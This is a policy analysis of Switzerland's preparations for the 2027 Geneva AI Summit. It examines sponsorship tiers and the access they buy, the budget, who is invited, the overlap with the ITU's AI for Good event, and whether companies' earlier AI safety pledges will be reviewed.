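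Outsiders can compare that promise with internal papers released under Switzerland's freedom of information law. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), from the ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA), contains draft decisions, a budget and sponsorship offers. The papers are older than the promise, which dates from August 2026, so the terms may have changed since.

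### The host

By December 2025 Swiss officials understood that India, as the current host, would choose the next one, and that other countries were interested. They set aside 130,000 francs for the bid, including a stand at the New Delhi expo, and Switzerland co-chaired some of India's working groups. In February, President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit. As with the COPs, nothing in the papers suggests that anyone examined the candidate's commercial interests.

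Those interests are fairly ordinary. Albert Rösti, who heads UVEK, told a business forum in September that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). But the government also wants to protect Geneva's position as a diplomatic centre. The June 2025 draft warns that UN headquarters wants to move digital policy to New York and that Gulf states are trying to attract international organisations. Switzerland hopes to become the home of AI governance, so it has some reason to want more from the summit than investment.

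It is less clear who will attend. The draft recommended inviting ministers, because hosting presidents and prime ministers would cost several million francs more, for things such as security and protocol. Parmelin has since spoken of welcoming global leaders.

### The delegate and the organisers

Gianotti ran CERN, which governments fund, from 2016 to 2025. That job is a much weaker tie to industry than Al Jaber's at ADNOC. Her task is to help shape the summit's focus, bring in prominent participants and encourage initiatives. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that UVEK leads the preparations and she has overall direction.

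The announcement of her appointment includes no declaration of interests. People who leave posts like hers at CERN often join boards or become advisers, and any positions she holds now would matter more than her years there. A published list of her current positions with no AI companies on it would settle whether she has ties to the industry.

The organisation below her has a more visible weakness. UVEK's communications office, BAKOM, manages the project, and the sponsorship brochure lists officials at BAKOM and the foreign ministry as the contacts for companies that want to sponsor the summit. The same two offices therefore raise the money and prepare the programme. This is convenient in a small administration, but it makes the no-influence promise harder to keep, since the people planning the sessions may know which companies have paid and how much.

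### Who gets in

Entry to the two-day core summit is by invitation only, and nobody can buy a ticket. Sponsors, however, get a fixed number of entries under the terms in the released papers:

| Tier | Minimum payment (francs) | Entries to the core summit | Part in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 | 6, including 2 VIP | panel seat in the official programme; own side event |
| Silver | 75,000 | 4 | own side event |
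| Bronze | 25,000 | 2 | none |
| Light | 5,000 | 1 | none |

Sponsors will probably take up only a small share of the places. The draft budget has catering for about 2,200 people, and outside partners had pledged 2.5 million francs by December 2025. If all of that money came from Gold sponsors, they would get 60 places, or 3% of the total. If it all came from Bronze sponsors, they would get 200, or 9%. The quality of their access matters more than the number of places. A Gold sponsor also gets two places at a VIP dinner for senior executives, and the brochure advertises access to the most influential decision-makers, depending on the level of partnership.

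The method for choosing the other guests is still open. The government says it will bring together governments, international organisations, researchers, business and civil society, but its August announcement includes no criteria for choosing among them and no quota for any group.

Cost could exclude many of them anyway. Alanoca and Okolo point out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that some participants will struggle to get visas. They ask for meaningful support for those who need it. The draft budget has 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside participants such as speakers, another 30,000 for visa coordination and invitation letters, and 100,000 for the VIP lounge. At the budgeted hotel rate of 200 francs a night, four nights and a 1,200-franc flight would come to 2,000 francs, so the money for expenses would cover 15 people.

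The total budget has grown since then, and other Swiss funds might pay for travel. Rösti also said in July that developing countries' participation was one of the subjects Switzerland wanted to stress in 2027, La Télé reported. So far there is no visible mechanism for keeping this promise. Early invitations would help and cost little, because people can apply for a Swiss short-stay visa up to six months before they travel.

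### The ITU's part

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, runs a separate yearly event in Geneva, AI for Good, but does not host the AI summit. AI for Good began in 2017 and drew about 11,000 people in 2025. The Swiss papers give its 2027 dates as 21–25 June, so it would overlap with the summit. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* also lists the two events as running alongside each other, together with a symposium on participatory AI research.

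By the ministries' figures, Britain spent about 43 million francs on its summit and France about 11 million. Switzerland expects to spend much less, partly because the ITU will already have brought many participants to Geneva. The ITU's event could also serve as the supporting programme, and sponsors' stands would probably be in its exhibition hall.

The ITU sells its own sponsorships, and the Swiss promise doesn't cover them. Microsoft was a top-tier sponsor in 2026. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists Microsoft's president of global affairs as a speaker, along with people from Amazon, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. It also lists Yoshua Bengio, and the companies might well have got speaking slots without any sponsorship. But a company that fails to get into the core summit could still meet visiting officials at AI for Good the same week.

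Critics already think that companies have too much influence at AI for Good. Alanoca and Okolo write that almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. They don't break the figure down, and a high share isn't surprising because the event is partly a trade show, with more than 100 demonstrations of AI and robotics in 2026.

Their other, more serious complaint is that the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane was censored at the 2025 event. Birhane says the organisers pressed her shortly before her keynote to cut parts of it, including references to Palestine and Israel and criticism of named technology companies. The ITU told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society, which neither confirms nor denies that its staff asked for the cuts. If they did, they may have been more worried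 about offending governments than sponsors, and this was one talk among hundreds. Still, it is a good reason for Switzerland to decide in advance who can ask a speaker to change a talk, and on what grounds.

Although the ITU has sponsor tiers, it gave government, UN agency and civil society delegations free entry to its event in 2026. Campaign groups accredited at the UN in Geneva could claim two passes each.

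### Safety on the programme

The government has fixed the two priorities but not the sessions. Its second priority covers the safe "use" of AI, which could easily mean how a hospital or a bank uses a finished product. Severe risks often arise earlier, when a company trains a model or tests it internally. The wording allows sessions on those subjects but doesn't guarantee them. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that the priorities are broad so that the programme can follow new developments.

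Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members of every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that in mid-November the government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the motion's aim. Twelve days later Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that after some hesitation the government was recommending a cross-party motion for more ambition and the money to match. If these are two different motions, the government may have accepted the call for more ambition but not the international rules.

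Andrey wants the summit to agree on an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and to build up independent testing. He suggests that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity could do for AI what the country's Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. That would give the summit something concrete to offer, though the institute would still need access to the companies' models.

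### Who is shaping the agenda

Switzerland has consulted quite widely. By December 2025 it had more than 80 topic suggestions from federal offices and outside groups, and its "Road to Geneva" series of preparatory events is open to businesses, researchers and civil society. One early workshop was invite-only, though the organisers published a report. About 40 people discussed the summit's aims at the government's invitation, and two senior Swiss officials moderated (Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026)). In ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), contributors ask for practical governance, open and auditable infrastructure, and tools that remain useful after the summit.

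The role of digitalswitzerland, an association whose members include many large companies, needs more explanation. It calls itself an official partner of the summit and is drafting an AI action plan for Switzerland. Its *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025) states that Rösti encouraged the work and that the association coordinates it with BAKOM and the consultancy Accenture. The association's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* calls the plan "an instrumental tool in shaping an impactful agenda" for the summit.

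The association may just be exaggerating its importance, and the plan is mainly about Swiss policy. But the government's promise covers "financial contributions", so a company or association that contributes staff time, a draft or a preparatory event could influence the agenda without the government breaking its promise.

### The final text

Nobody outside the organising team can yet tell what, if anything, governments will sign in Geneva. The August announcement states the aim as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches". The older brochure described a more specific plan, in which working groups would produce results such as declarations or agreements before the summit. The draft budget allows for about five groups, each with online meetings and one meeting in Geneva. Netzwoche also reports the idea of an "AI codex" from Switzerland.

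If working groups write the texts before the summit, their membership will matter more than the guest list. A company could say little at the summit because its experts had already agreed on the wording in the spring. Whether company experts serve as members or witnesses therefore has to be decided before the groups start drafting.

### Sponsors and pledges

In December 2025 the two ministries had 3.4 million francs of their own, part of it in staff time, and the 2.5 million in outside pledges. If those figures held, outside partners would cover roughly 40% of the cost. Companies would cover less than that, because the partners also include cantons, foundations and universities. But a single Gold payment would cover about 4% of the budget. According to the June 2025 draft, the summit could not take place in Switzerland unless the gap was filled.

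The sponsorship terms don't fit the later promise very well. The brochure invites Swiss organisations to help shape the summit financially and in its content. In its timeline, programme planning starts in September 2026 with working groups, "partners" and stakeholders, and elsewhere the brochure uses "partner" to mean a sponsor. The clearest problem is that a Gold sponsor gets a panel seat. Choosing who speaks is part of making a programme, though the government could argue that one panellist doesn't set the agenda. The government could resolve this by limiting paid speaking slots to side events.

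The ministries promised to treat interested sponsors equally, required a sufficient link to Switzerland, and approached Swiss organisations first. None of these measures tests a sponsor's conduct. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, so the required link to Switzerland wouldn't rule them out, whether or not they had kept their promises from Seoul.

The August announcement contains nothing about reviewing those promises or the newer ones in the Paris Call. Geneva is a good place to review them because the summit comes more than two years after the Seoul deadline. A review may also be easier there than at the next summit, which the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models and was one of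 the Seoul signatories without a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked. The UAE would be reviewing a state-owned developer, much as it presided over talks on oil at COP28. Switzerland could at least give the UAE a public list of unfinished promises and ask it to commit, before the Geneva summit ends, to holding a session on them.

### What Switzerland could publish before June

Anyone can request official documents under Swiss law, which is how the sponsorship terms came out. But requests take time, and officials can black out passages. Five documents would let outsiders check most of the plan without them:

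1. **The final sponsorship terms and a list of sponsors.** The list should include what each one paid, any help in kind, and the entries and speaking slots it received.
2. **Declarations of interests** for Gianotti and the officials who choose speakers and working group members.
3. **The invitation rules**, preferably by January so that people have time to get visas, and later a guest list with employers and the source of each invitation.
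4. **The membership of the working groups**, with the written requests they receive from companies and governments.
5. **A progress table for earlier pledges**, showing which companies have published a safety framework, what they have changed since, and when Geneva will discuss it.
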